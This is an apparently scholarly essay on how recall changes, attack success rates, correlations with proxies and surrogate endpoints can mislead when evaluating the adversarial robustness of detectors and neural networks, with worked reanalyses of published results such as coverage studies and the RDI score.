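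The choice of threshold can greatly change a detector's recall even when no one is trying to evade it. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) tests detectors that look for malicious activity in the sessions of AI agents. A Qwen language model had a recall of 0.732 with a false-positive rate of 7.3%, meaning that it wrongly flagged 7.3% of the sessions in which no attack took effect. When the false-positive rate had to stay below 5%, its recall was only 0.007, because it had given many sessions the same confidence and no threshold could separate them. Three trained detectors kept a recall above 0.92 under the same limit. At that setting, an attack could lower Qwen's recall by at most 0.007, so Qwen would look extremely robust if judged by the change in recall.

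Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, measured attack success rate (ASR) on Windows malware at three thresholds. Under the same PGD attack, the average ASR against one of their defended detectors was 40% at a false-positive rate of 0.5%, 27% at 1% and 18% at 2%. The looser thresholds also brought more files into the test, so the three figures cover different sets of malware. Still, the ASR fell by more than half between the strictest and loosest thresholds, with the same model weights and the same attack.

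### Fifteen intrusion detectors

In *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, Alatawi (2026) tested 15 network intrusion detectors with eight attacks. The attacks altered records of malicious traffic to fool one neural network, and Alatawi then tried the same records on the other 14 detectors. Average recall fell from 0.87 to 0.67.

The fall understates the effect of the attacks. The 0.87 comes from 230,879 clean malicious records, but the 0.67 comes from a mixture of those records and 205,224 altered ones. If a share w of the malicious records is altered, then

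recall on the mixture = (1 − w) × clean recall + w × recall under attack

and the measured drop is only w times the real one. Here w is 0.47, which puts average recall on the altered records at about 0.44 and the real drop at about 0.43. This agrees with the average ASR of 0.56 that Alatawi reports for the undefended detectors. (The abstract gives 0.41, which does not fit the recall figures.) *Adversarial Co-Evolution* also mixes clean and attacked malware in its test set.

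Alatawi proposes a Robustness Index to combine several measures:

RI = (balanced accuracy + macro-F1 − ASR + 1) / 3

Balanced accuracy is the average of recall on malicious traffic and the share of normal traffic that the detector does not flag. F1 combines recall with precision, which is the share of items assigned to a class that belong to it. Macro-F1 is the average of F1 over the two classes. Balanced accuracy and macro-F1 are both computed on the mixed test set. The index runs from 0 to 1.

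The last two columns of the table below are calculated from Alatawi's published figures. Over all 15 detectors, this calculation gives averages of 0.56 for ASR and 0.68 for RI, the same as Alatawi's. The last row is an imaginary detector that flags everything.

| Detector | Clean recall | Reported drop | Recall on altered records | RI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
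| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.43 | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| LightGBM | 0.98 | 0.11 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.91 | 0.11 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| Random forest | 0.97 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.66 |
| Flags everything | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.58 |

Naive Bayes and linear discriminant analysis have the two smallest recall drops because their recall was low to begin with, and they are among the three weakest detectors by RI. LightGBM has the highest RI and found far more of the altered records than either of them, so RI is clearly better than recall change for comparing these models.

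The useless detector, which flags everything, still scores 0.58 on the index, higher than linear discriminant analysis and about level with naive Bayes. Flagging everything guarantees an ASR of 0, which offsets its balanced accuracy of 0.5 and macro-F1 of 0.23.

The detectors also had different false-positive rates. Alatawi's figures for clean traffic imply that LightGBM flagged about 6% of normal records and the multilayer perceptron about 1%. LightGBM's lead on the altered records, 0.75 against 0.68, could therefore be partly due to a looser threshold. These results also don't show how the detectors would perform against attacks designed for each of them.

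### Losses hidden by gains

Recall can stay the same while a detector's answers on individual items change. For example, a detector that flags each item with probability 0.7, independently each time, finds about 700 of 1,000 malicious items before an attack. Under attack, it misses about 210 of these but finds about 210 that it had missed before. Recall is about 0.7 both times, but the ASR on the items it detected before the attack is about 30%.

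*CORA* (Woo, Kong and colleagues, 2026) looked for hidden changes of this kind in systems that find sound recordings from a written description. A language model rewrote each description as a command, a question, an indirect request, a key phrase and a statement, and the study tracked the same recording's rank in the search results. Human checkers judged that 98.3% of the rewrites they examined kept the original meaning. Testing five rewrites for each of 3,305 recordings on four retrieval systems gave 66,100 comparisons. CORA averages over all five rewrites, so they are not attacks, since an attacker would pick the worst rewrite for each recording.

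Retrieval researchers often use recall at 5, the share of searches that put the right recording in the top five. It drops when the right recording falls from rank 5 to rank 6 but doesn't change when the recording falls from rank 6 to rank 100. Woo and colleagues instead subtract the old rank from the new one and average the results, so a positive number means recordings moved down the list on average.

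For a system called MS-CLAP, recall at 5 rose from 17.37% to 20.44% after rewriting. It seemed to benefit from the change in wording. But the average rank change was only −2.67 places, in a search over thousands of recordings, and even that small gain came from a single data set:

| Data set | Change in MS-CLAP's recall at 5 (percentage points) | Average rank change |
|---|---|---|
| AudioCaps | +21.5 | −109.96 |
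| Clotho | −6.1 | +45.57 |
| MACS | −6.4 | +72.67 |
| MECAT | −1.6 | +18.21 |

The recall changes are averages over the five kinds of rewrite, calculated from the published results. MS-CLAP's gain on AudioCaps reflects its poor starting point more than robustness. With the original descriptions, it put the right recording in the top five only 10.1% of the time, compared with 54% to 69% for the other three systems.

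The average rank change equals the difference between the average ranks, so gains and losses cancel in this measure, as they do in recall, although Woo and colleagues present it as a way to see what happens to individual recordings. They found that the total for MS-CLAP was misleading only when they split the results by data set, and splitting recall at 5 would have shown this just as well. Following each recording is useful mainly because it allows other summaries, such as the share of comparisons in which the rank got worse, which was 49.91%.

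The choice of measure also affected which system looked more robust. Recall at 5 fell less with MGA (2.83 percentage points) than with M2D (5.31), but recordings fell further in the ranking on average with MGA (30.34 places) than with M2D (2.46). Here again, M2D's average is small because a gain of 80.54 places on MACS offset losses on the other three data sets.

### Detections that remain but are wrong

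An object detector draws labelled boxes around the things in a picture. Attacks usually make the boxes disappear, so monitoring tools often treat a falling number of boxes as a sign of trouble. Kang and Baek (2026), in *Fluently Lying*, tested whether the number of boxes really falls along with accuracy. They measured accuracy by mean average precision (mAP), a standard score from 0 to 1 that depends on whether boxes have the right label and position. Their Quality Corruption Index is

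QCI = percentage fall in mAP − percentage fall in the number of detections

A value near 0 means the two fall together. A large positive value means many boxes remain but most are wrong.

Kang and Baek ran PGD on ordinary detectors and on four spiking neural networks, whose units communicate in pulses. With a budget of 8/255, YOLOv3-tiny, an ordinary detector, lost 99.6% of its detections and 95.9% of its mAP, giving it a QCI of −3.7. EMS-YOLO, one of the spiking networks, lost only 29.0% of its detections, but its mAP fell from 0.528 to 0.042, giving it a QCI of 63.0.

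The results for EMS-YOLO at smaller budgets are even stranger:

| Budget | Fall in detections | Fall in mAP |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 75.4% | 59.1% |
| 4/255 | 72.2% | 81.0% |
| 8/255 | 29.0% | 92.0% |

As the attacker's budget grew, EMS-YOLO's accuracy fell further, but it lost fewer detections. The model would therefore seem most robust to the most damaging attack if robustness were judged by the number of detections.

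Recall counts only correct detections, so it can fall even when the total number of detections does not. In one of Kang and Baek's examples, a picture contained five objects and the attacked network still drew five boxes, all in places where there was no object. False alarms had replaced the correct detections one for one, and recall on that picture was 0.

This happened in only one of the four spiking networks, and it depended on the attack. When Kang and Baek used APGD with 100 steps, EMS-YOLO lost 89.0% of its detections and 89.4% of its mAP, so the two measures agreed again. The attack tries to lower the total confidence of the boxes, so a more thorough search removes more of them. The detection count also includes only boxes with a confidence of at least 0.25, while mAP includes boxes down to 0.001. Still, one counterexample is enough to show that researchers need to check the link between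 detections and accuracy before relying on it.

### Making recall figures comparable

The first fix is to give every detector the same false-positive rate. Li, Akil and Bertino did this by setting each detector's threshold on the same harmless files, at rates of 0.5%, 1% and 2%. Model C cannot pass such a test because it gives every item the same score, so any threshold that keeps false positives this low also misses all the malware.

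Researchers should also measure false alarms under attack, because an attack can increase them. In *Binarization as an Attack Surface*, a gradient attack caused the most missed intrusions in both families of detectors, but random noise caused the most false alarms. *Silent Blindness* (2026) studies hardware faults in malware detectors, not altered inputs, but it offers a useful way to report missed detections and false alarms together. It compares each faulty detector with its fault-free version on the same inputs. It labels a large enough loss of recall "evasion" and a large enough rise in false positives "denial-of-service". A fault that causes both counts as evasion, because malware still gets through.

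The second repair is to compare results item by item. For each detector, authors can report how many malicious items it found both times, lost, gained and missed both times. These four numbers are enough to calculate every version of recall change and ASR discussed above, and they show whether gains have hidden losses. They also make small changes easier to detect. The standard error of the recall change is

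√(L + G − (L − G)²/N) / N

The standard error of the change in recall is 0.007 for Model B, which lost 50 items out of 1,000 and gained none. Testing Model B on two separate sets of 1,000 items would have given a standard error of 0.022, about three times as large.

ASR is also hard to compare between detectors, because each detector finds a different set of malware before any attack. Li, Akil and Bertino therefore attacked only the files that all nine of their detectors had found. This gives every detector the same test, but it favours files that are easy to detect, and the weakest detector largely determines which files remain. At the strictest threshold, only 54 of the 1,337 malware samples from September 2024 were left.

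The third repair is to report clean recall and recall under attack as well as the drop. *ARIA* (Li, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2022) does this for a system that matches altered pictures to their originals. Its recall was 91.6% without an attack and 85.1% under attack, compared with 80.1% and 0.0% for an earlier system. The new system did better in both conditions, which a reader could not tell from its 6.5-point drop alone.

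Clean recall is especially important when the ASR covers only files that every detector found. Li, Akil and Bertino tested two defences against MalGuise, an attack that rewrites malware without changing what it does. Training on rewritten versions of recent malware brought the average ASR down from 13% to 5%. Adding rewritten versions of older malware brought it down to 3%, but clean recall fell by 32% to 44%. The ASR could not reflect that loss because the files the second defence no longer found had dropped out of the test.

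## How far does a correlation with a proxy carry over to robustness itself?

Recall change and attack success rate only partly reflect true robustness, so a new score can correlate well with one of these proxies and poorly with true robustness. Let S be the score, P the proxy and R true robustness (for example, each model's average r*), and let r(S,P) be the correlation between S and P across a set of models. Authors publish r(S,P), but readers want to know r(S,R). How much r(S,P) reveals about r(S,R) depends on r(P,R), which nobody can calculate for models whose r* is unknown.

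### What two correlations guarantee about a third

Two positive correlations do not always imply a third. In the film data in *Paradoxes in Film Ratings*, newer films tend to be longer (a correlation of 0.51) and longer films tend to have higher ratings (0.32), yet newer films have slightly lower ratings (−0.15). The two known correlations only set limits on the third. The lower limit is

r(S,R) ≥ r(S,P)·r(P,R) − √((1 − r(S,P)²)(1 − r(P,R)²))

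and the upper limit is the same with a plus sign in place of the minus.

The proof in a LessWrong post, *when is correlation transitive*, takes only a few lines. Rescale S, P and R so that each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and write a for r(S,P) and b for r(P,R). Then split S and R into a part that follows P and a remainder that is uncorrelated with P:

S = aP + √(1 − a²)·E

R = bP + √(1 − b²)·F

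The correlation between two rescaled quantities is the average of their product, so

r(S,R) = ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))·r(E,F)

The correlation between the remainders, r(E,F), cannot be lower than −1, and putting −1 into the equation gives the bound.

Whitehill and Ramakrishnan (2018), in *Automatic Classifiers as Scientific Instruments*, treat a correlation as the cosine of the angle between two arrows. A correlation of 0.8 is an angle of about 37°. If the new score S is 37° from the proxy P, and P is 37° from true robustness R, then S and R are at most 74° apart, so their correlation is at least 0.28. A correlation of 0.7 is an angle of about 46°. Two of those angles add up to slightly more than 90°, so S and R could have a correlation slightly below 0.

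| r(S,P) | r(P,R) | Lowest possible r(S,R) | Product | Highest possible r(S,R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.02 | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.45 | 0.83 |

If a score correlates positively with a proxy, and the proxy with true robustness, the score is guaranteed to correlate positively with true robustness only if the squares of those two correlations add up to more than 1. Before calibration, for example, GREAT Score had a correlation of 0.66 with AutoAttack's ranking of 17 networks. That guarantees a positive correlation with true robustness only if AutoAttack's own correlation with true robustness is above 0.75. It may well be, but comparing GREAT Score with AutoAttack gives no evidence about that.

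The worst case can arise naturally. Suppose an attack can do badly either because a network is robust or because its gradients are misleading, and these two causes are unrelated and matter equally. Then the proxy P is the sum of robustness R and a second quantity M, which measures how misleading the gradients are. A score that measures only M has a correlation of 0.71 with P, and P has a correlation of 0.71 with R, but the score has no correlation with R.

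The "Product" column of the table gives the r(S,R) to expect if the remainders E and F are unrelated. Whitehill and Ramakrishnan prove that it is also the average over all the ways S could have the given correlation with P, if every way is equally likely. But a score and an attack that both rely on gradients may well share errors, so the product could be too high. Even if S matches the proxy perfectly, with r(S,P) equal to 1, r(S,R) is only as high as r(P,R), and the score has all the faults of the attack.

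The two correlations must also describe the same population of models. Safer and Watson (2008), in *Using Correlation in Studies of Studies*, worked out how high two correlations must be to guarantee a given value for the third, so that variables from different studies could be linked. Doing that here would be risky because an attack's correlation with exact r* on tiny networks may not hold for large ones.

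Whitehill and Ramakrishnan also calculated how often such a chain gives a correlation with the wrong sign when a detector learns to imitate a psychological measure, such as a stress questionnaire, and then replaces it in research. Using figures from two published studies, they put the chance at around 20% for the study with 14 participants and 30% for the study with 20. A significance test does not protect against this, because the detector's correlation can be highly significant and still have the wrong sign. For five networks, with r(S,P) = 0.8 and r(P,R) = 0.5, their formula gives a 12% chance that the score ranks the networks in the wrong direction overall.

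### What each coefficient ignores

The correlations above are Pearson correlations, which measure how closely the points follow a straight line. Spearman's ρ is the Pearson correlation of the ranks, so it ignores the size of the gaps between models. Kendall's τ also ignores the gaps and only counts how many pairs of models the two measures put in the same order. The three can differ greatly:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 |
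|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy under attack (%) | 50 | 51 | 52 | 53 | 70 |
| Score | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 10 |

Here Pearson's r is 0.90, Spearman's ρ is 0 and Kendall's τ is −0.2. The score identifies the one exceptional model but ranks the other four in reverse order. Pearson's r is high because of that one model. The rank coefficients, however, give a difference of one percentage point the same weight as a difference of 17, although one point may be only noise.

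Correlation does not detect systematic error. If a score makes every model look ten times as robust as it is, the score still correlates perfectly with robustness. No correlation can therefore show that a score's values are safe to use as distances.

The three-variable bound holds for Spearman's ρ because ρ is a Pearson correlation. Kendall's τ has a simpler bound. If S and R put two models in opposite orders, then P must disagree with one of them about that pair, so (without ties)

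τ(S,R) ≥ τ(S,P) + τ(P,R) − 1

Two τ values of 0.7 therefore guarantee that the third τ is at least 0.4. This is higher than the Pearson bound for two correlations of 0.7, but τ is usually lower than the Pearson correlation for the same data. For normally distributed data, a Pearson correlation of 0.7 corresponds to a τ of about 0.49, and two τ values of 0.49 don't guarantee a positive third τ. The logit margins that Ngnawé and colleagues tested had a τ of at least 0.68 with FAB's distances on 30 of 32 networks. On those networks, the margins must have a positive τ with the true distances if FAB's distances have a τ above 0.32 with the true distances.

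### How uncertain is a correlation from a few models?

A published r(S,P) is itself only an estimate, because another sample of models would give a different value. The usual way to calculate a confidence interval is Fisher's transformation. First convert the correlation to

z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r))

For n independent models, z has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). The 95% interval for z is therefore z ± 1.96/√(n − 3), and converting each end back with r = (e^(2z) − 1)/(e^(2z) + 1) gives the interval for the correlation.

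For r = 0.8 and five models, z is 1.10 and the standard error is 0.71. The interval for z runs from −0.29 to 2.48, which gives correlations from −0.28 to 0.99.

| Observed r | Models | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5 | −0.28 to 0.99 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 0.34 to 0.95 |
| 0.8 | 30 | 0.62 to 0.90 |
| 0.8 | 100 | 0.72 to 0.86 |

Psychologists often have far more data. *Convergent validity issues (1)* (2024) compares a short questionnaire with a longer one in 259 people attending clinics in Quito. The correlation was 0.91, with an interval from 0.88 to 0.93. (The short questionnaire consists entirely of questions from the longer one, so a high correlation is no surprise.)

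The formula assumes roughly normal data and gives slightly too narrow an interval for Spearman's ρ. Even so, the interval for GREAT Score's correlation of 0.66 on 17 networks is wide, from 0.26 to 0.87. At the lower end, AutoAttack's correlation with true robustness would have to be above 0.96 to guarantee that GREAT Score also correlates positively with true robustness. With four networks, as in the check of the Fisher-information scores, an observed correlation of 0.8 has an interval from −0.70 to almost 1. These intervals account only for chance in the choice of models, not for error in the proxy.

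### Four ways the choice of models can mislead

**A third variable.** Clean accuracy can raise both the score and the proxy. Suppose each has a correlation of 0.8 with clean accuracy, and they have a correlation of 0.7 with each other. The partial correlation, which removes the part of each that follows clean accuracy in a straight line, is

r(S,P | A) = (r(S,P) − r(S,A)·r(P,A)) / √((1 − r(S,A)²)(1 − r(P,A)²))

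where A is clean accuracy. Here it is (0.70 − 0.64)/0.36, or 0.17, so most of the original agreement came from accuracy.

Partial correlation also needs many models. On eight networks, calibrated GREAT Score and clean accuracy each correlated with the RobustBench ranking at ρ = 0.90. If their correlation with each other were 0.95, the partial correlation between GREAT Score and the ranking would be 0.33, with an interval from −0.56 to 0.87. Controlling for clean accuracy can also remove too much, because a model cannot be robust on an input it gets wrong, which makes clean accuracy partly a component of robust accuracy. Reporting both the raw and partial correlations is sensible.

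**Pooling two groups.** Ordinary networks have almost no robust accuracy under a strong attack, while adversarially trained ones have a good deal. Any score that tells the two groups apart will correlate with the proxy, even if it cannot rank the networks within either group:

| | Ordinary networks | Adversarially trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy (%) | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 51, 52, 53, 54 |
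| Score | 2, 4, 1, 3 | 12, 14, 11, 13 |

Pearson's r is 0.97 across all eight networks but exactly 0 within each group. Using ranks does not solve the problem, since the pooled ρ is 0.76 and the pooled τ 0.57. Calculating the correlation within each group does, as does subtracting each group's average from its members' values before combining them. The single undefended network in Olivier and Raj's data raised the correlation for a real score in the same way.

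Averaging over many groups can also hide failures. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) examined 24 measures meant to predict how well a network will do on new data. Earlier work had summarised such measures by averages, but this study looked at how often each one ranked networks wrongly in each of many settings. None was reliable in every setting. Some did well in most, so a measure could have a good average even if it failed completely in a few. A robustness score's result on its worst group is therefore worth reporting alongside its average.

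**Too narrow a range.** A good score can look poor if the models are nearly alike. If a score has a correlation of r with the proxy, and a new set of models has u times the spread in the proxy but the same scatter around the line, the new correlation is

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

A correlation of 0.8 falls to 0.32 when the spread among the networks tested shrinks to a quarter, and rises to 0.94 when it doubles, even though the score is no better or worse. This may have lowered GREAT Score's correlation, since most of its 17 networks had similar robust accuracy. Authors can reduce the problem by also reporting the typical error in predicting the proxy from the score, in percentage points, which does not depend on the spread in this way.

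Counting variants of the same architecture as independent models can make the confidence interval for a correlation too narrow. Suppose five architectures are each trained four times with slightly different settings, and the correlation across the 20 models is 0.8. Fisher's formula with n = 20 gives a 95% confidence interval from 0.55 to 0.92. But if the four versions of each architecture behave almost identically, the data contain only about five independent observations, and the interval is −0.28 to 0.99. Authors can average the versions of each architecture before computing the correlation, or estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole architectures.

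Variants are still useful for testing whether a score is stable. *Position* (2025), a paper on measures of generalisation, points out that modest changes to a network's size, settings or training method barely affect its performance, and recommends checking whether a measure is equally stable. A robustness score that varies sharply between near-identical networks is probably responding to something other than robustness.

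### The coverage study

The largest early check of this kind tested coverage, an idea from software engineering. In software, coverage is the share of a program's code that its tests run. In neural networks, neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold on at least one test input. Researchers then proposed several similar measures, hoping that well-tested networks would be more robust.

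Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, tested this on 100 networks. They began with 25 from the LeNet, VGG, ResNet and GoogLeNet families, using 14 designs on MNIST and 11 of the same designs on CIFAR-10. They attacked each network with FGSM (a one-step gradient attack), JSMA (which changes the few most influential pixels) and CW. They then retrained each network three times, each time adding the successful examples from one attack, which produced the other 75 networks. For these networks they calculated 25 metrics: 8 of coverage, 2 of robustness and 15 describing the attacks and defences.

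Neuron coverage correlated negatively with CLEVER (Kendall's τ between −0.16 and −0.29), so the two measures ranked only about 35% to 42% of pairs of networks in the same order. On MNIST, none of the other coverage measures correlated significantly with robustness. On CIFAR-10, three of them correlated negatively with CLEVER and one had a weak positive correlation. Retrained networks whose new training examples added more coverage did not gain more robustness.

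The evidence for a negative relationship is weak. If two measures were unrelated, τ across 56 independent networks would fall between −0.18 and 0.18 about 95% of the time. But the 56 MNIST networks are four versions each of 14 designs. If each design's four versions count as one observation, the range widens to ±0.39, which includes every τ reported for neuron coverage. The results still make the claim at issue, a strong positive correlation with CLEVER, unlikely.

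Dong and colleagues also repeated the analysis within each family. Many correlations in the GoogLeNet family had the opposite sign from those in the LeNet and VGG families, especially the correlations between properties of the attacks and the gain in robustness from retraining. Pooling the families would have hidden this reversal. Dong and colleagues suggest that GoogLeNet's wide layers are responsible, but the reversal could also be due to chance, since the family contained only three designs. CLEVER was also so slow on GoogLeNet that they cut its calculation to 50 images.

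The study's biggest limitation is the two metrics it used as its reference for robustness. One was CLEVER, an estimate that can fail badly when gradients are misleading. The other was a global Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how fast a network's outputs can change with its input. Like the logit margin, this limit grows when all the logits are scaled up, although r* stays the same. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that it is uncertain how well their metrics reflect robustness.

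This uncertainty affects negative results as much as positive ones. If a score is uncorrelated with a proxy that has a correlation of 0.8 with true robustness, the score's correlation with true robustness can still be anywhere from −0.6 to 0.6.

### Later work on coverage

Later studies have mostly supported the doubts. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, counts 19 empirical studies of coverage up to May 2025 and calls the evidence on its link with model quality generally discouraging. One exception is a 2024 study in which Yan and colleagues compared test sets of equal size with different shares of adversarial examples. Surprise Coverage, which compares a network's response to a test input with its responses to training data, rose with the number of errors the test sets exposed, but measures based on the output of single neurons did not.

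Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, went beyond correlation by deliberately changing coverage. They replicated an earlier study on four data sets and nine models, and sorted new test cases by whether they raised coverage or left it unchanged. They then retrained networks on one group or the other and found no significant difference in their quality. This is better evidence than a correlation across existing networks, because differences in the starting networks' design or clean accuracy cannot explain the result. However, they still used attacks to measure quality.

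Harel-Canada and colleagues also intervened on coverage by changing PGD to look for inputs that produced high neuron coverage as well as wrong answers. *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (2022) reports that the modified search found fewer useful test inputs.

A more recent dispute concerns Neural Coverage (NLC), which Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2023. With no true values to check it against, they assumed a correct order for several test sets and counted which measures reproduced it. For example, they assumed that 10,000 real images should have higher coverage than 100,000 noisy copies of 100 images, which should have higher coverage than 10,000 such copies. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) objects that this order may be wrong. Two pictures that look alike to a person can produce very different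 activity inside a network, so the noisy copies may be more varied than they seem. The assumed order is itself a proxy, and Yuan and colleagues in effect took its correlation with the true values, r(P,R), to be 1.

Kim and colleagues also found a fault in NLC that does not depend on any proxy. NLC is based on the variance of the neurons' outputs, which can fall when new tests are added. For example, outputs of 10 and −10 have a variance of 100, but adding 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. NLC's inventors chose to ignore any input that lowers the total, so the final value depends on the order of the tests. Kim and colleagues saw it drop by up to 10.42% when they changed the order.

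### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers have worked on a similar problem for decades. A trial that waits for patients to die or have heart attacks can take years, so researchers often use a surrogate endpoint, such as blood pressure, that they can measure sooner. Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, trace the formal theory to the statistician Ross Prentice, who in 1989 asked when a test of a treatment's effect on the surrogate is also a valid test of its effect on the true endpoint. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events in trials* sets out four criteria, which carry over to robustness if the treatment is a defence and the surrogate is a score:

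| Prentice's criterion | Equivalent for a robustness score |
|---|---|
| The treatment affects the true endpoint | The defence changes r* |
| The treatment affects the surrogate | The defence changes the score |
| The true endpoint depends on the surrogate | r* is related to the score |
| For a given value of the surrogate, the true endpoint does not depend on the treatment | Among networks with the same score, r* is the same on average with or without the defence |

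A correlation across models addresses only the third criterion. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls the fourth a very high and probably unrealistic standard. Whether a surrogate meets it also depends on the treatment, so a surrogate that works for one drug may fail for another. Similarly, a score could capture the whole benefit of adversarial training but miss the effect of a new defence.

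Even meeting all four criteria does not prove that a treatment's effect on the surrogate causes its effect on the true endpoint. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* explains that a common cause of the surrogate and the outcome can make the analysis misleading. In the "surrogate paradox", a treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. For instance, a drug might prevent two deaths by improving the surrogate and cause three by another route. *Why clinical trial outcomes fail to translate into benefits for patients* reports that the diabetes drug rosiglitazone effectively lowered blood glucose in a well-conducted trial, but the European Union later withdrew it over concerns about an increased risk of heart problems.

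Medical statisticians therefore distinguish patient-level association, where patients with better surrogate values have better outcomes, from trial-level association, where treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the outcome more. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* reports that candidate surrogates usually show the first but less often the second. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises on whether the health service should pay for new treatments, says patient-level association alone is not enough.

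Within most of the networks that Ngnawé and colleagues tested, logit margins tracked distance to the boundary, which is like a patient-level association. This doesn't guarantee a trial-level association, because a "defence" that doubled all the logits would double every margin without changing r*. A trial-level check would apply many different defences to the same starting networks and compare the change in the score with the change in robustness for each defence.

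*Progression-free survival as a surrogate for overall survival in oncology trials* says that the medical frameworks it considered for such checks require a trial-level correlation of at least 0.6. Its own main test used the stricter standard of R² ≥ 0.6, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.77. Weir and Taylor describe the "surrogate threshold effect", the smallest improvement in the surrogate that predicts some improvement in the true endpoint. A robustness score could have a similar threshold, so that users know how large a score difference between two models must be to predict a difference in true robustness.

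A surrogate can still be valid if it disagrees with the true endpoint in a single trial. In simulated cancer-screening trials with a valid surrogate, *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint* found a significant effect on the surrogate 76% of the time but on deaths only 37% of the time, because deaths gave the trials less statistical power. Many trials would therefore show a benefit on the surrogate alone. Medical researchers can settle such cases by running larger trials and waiting for more deaths. For most neural networks, running an attack for longer can only lower the upper bound on r*, and r* itself remains unknown.

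## What do the numbers of one published check support?

The Robustness Difference Index (RDI) makes a good test case for these limits, because its inventors published the values behind their check. Song, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *RDI*, start from the idea that a robust network keeps the classes well apart internally. For each test item they record a feature vector, a list of numbers from just before the network's final output, and group the items by the class that the network predicts. IntraD is the average distance from an item's vector to the centre of its class. InterD is the average distance from the class centres to their common centre. Then

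RDI = (InterD − IntraD) / max(InterD, IntraD)

which runs from −1 to 1. If the classes have an average spread of 2 and their centres lie 4 from the common centre, RDI is 0.5. The calculation needs no attack and took about a thirtieth of the time of PGD.

RDI revises ROBY, a score from Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020). For each pair of classes, ROBY adds the two classes' spreads and subtracts the distance between their centres, so a lower value is supposed to mean more robustness. It then rescales the results within each network and averages them. Song and colleagues object that this rescaling makes values hard to compare across networks.

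Both papers call ASR the "gold standard" of robustness. But when Song and colleagues argue for a score without attacks, they warn that attack-based evaluation depends heavily on the choice of attack and can be biased, and their own check is subject to the same bias.

### The published values

Song and colleagues attacked six networks on each of four image collections, seven on Tiny-ImageNet (a reduced ImageNet with 200 classes) and five on a set of spoken commands. For images they averaged the ASR of four attacks: PGD, the similar RFGSM, CW and Square Attack, which makes random changes and sees only the network's outputs. Adversarial accuracy is 1 minus that average. These are the results for CIFAR-10:

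| Network | Clean accuracy | RDI | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 81.3% | 0.395 | 8.9% |
| ResNet101 | 83.4% | 0.432 | 16.4% |
| ResNet50 | 84.2% | 0.442 | 18.8% |
| DenseNet121 | 84.0% | 0.445 | 20.3% |
| DenseNet161 | 82.1% | 0.475 | 21.8% |
| AlexNet | 80.8% | 0.485 | 25.2% |

RDI and adversarial accuracy put the six networks in the same order, which a random ordering would do one time in 720. For the Pearson correlation, take each value's deviation from its column's mean. The products of the paired deviations add up to 0.00877, and the squares add up to 0.00523 for RDI and 0.01552 for adversarial accuracy, so

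r = 0.00877 / √(0.00523 × 0.01552) = 0.97

Fisher's transformation gives a 95% interval for the correlation from 0.77 to 0.997. The correlation remains high (r = 0.94) without MobileNetV2, the weakest network. The interval is probably too narrow, though, because the two ResNets are similar to each other, as are the two DenseNets. If the six networks count as only four independent ones, the interval for the same correlation runs from 0.19 to almost 1.

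The two orders also agree on the other five data sets. This is evidence of association, and it is stronger because the most robust architecture isn't always the same. AlexNet was the least robust network on MNIST and CIFAR-100 but the most robust on CIFAR-10, and its RDI rank matched each time. The agreement also doesn't depend much on averaging the attacks. Of the 20 combinations of image data set and attack, 16 give exactly RDI's order, and the other four differ only in the order of two adjacent networks.

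### Would clean accuracy have done as well?

The same published values allow a comparison with clean accuracy, which takes even less computation than RDI. All the correlations below are calculated from these values. ROBY's correlation with ASR should be positive, because both are meant to be high for weak networks.

| Data set | Networks | RDI and adversarial accuracy | 95% interval | Clean and adversarial accuracy | ROBY and ASR |
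|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 6 | 0.92 | 0.42 to 0.99 | −0.77 | −0.33 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 6 | 0.97 | 0.75 to 0.997 | −0.38 | −0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 6 | 0.97 | 0.77 to 0.997 | 0.00 | −0.04 |
| CIFAR-100 | 6 | 0.92 | 0.43 to 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.62 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 7 | 0.81 | 0.15 to 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Spoken commands | 5 | 0.99 | 0.80 to 0.999 | −0.30 | −0.68 |

Clean accuracy and RDI rank the networks identically on CIFAR-100, and their rankings differ by one swap on Tiny-ImageNet. On both datasets, clean accuracy has a higher Pearson correlation with adversarial accuracy than RDI does. Controlling for clean accuracy lowers RDI's correlation on CIFAR-100 from 0.92 to 0.25, and six networks are far too few to distinguish that from zero. The results on the two hardest datasets therefore provide no evidence that RDI adds any information beyond clean accuracy.

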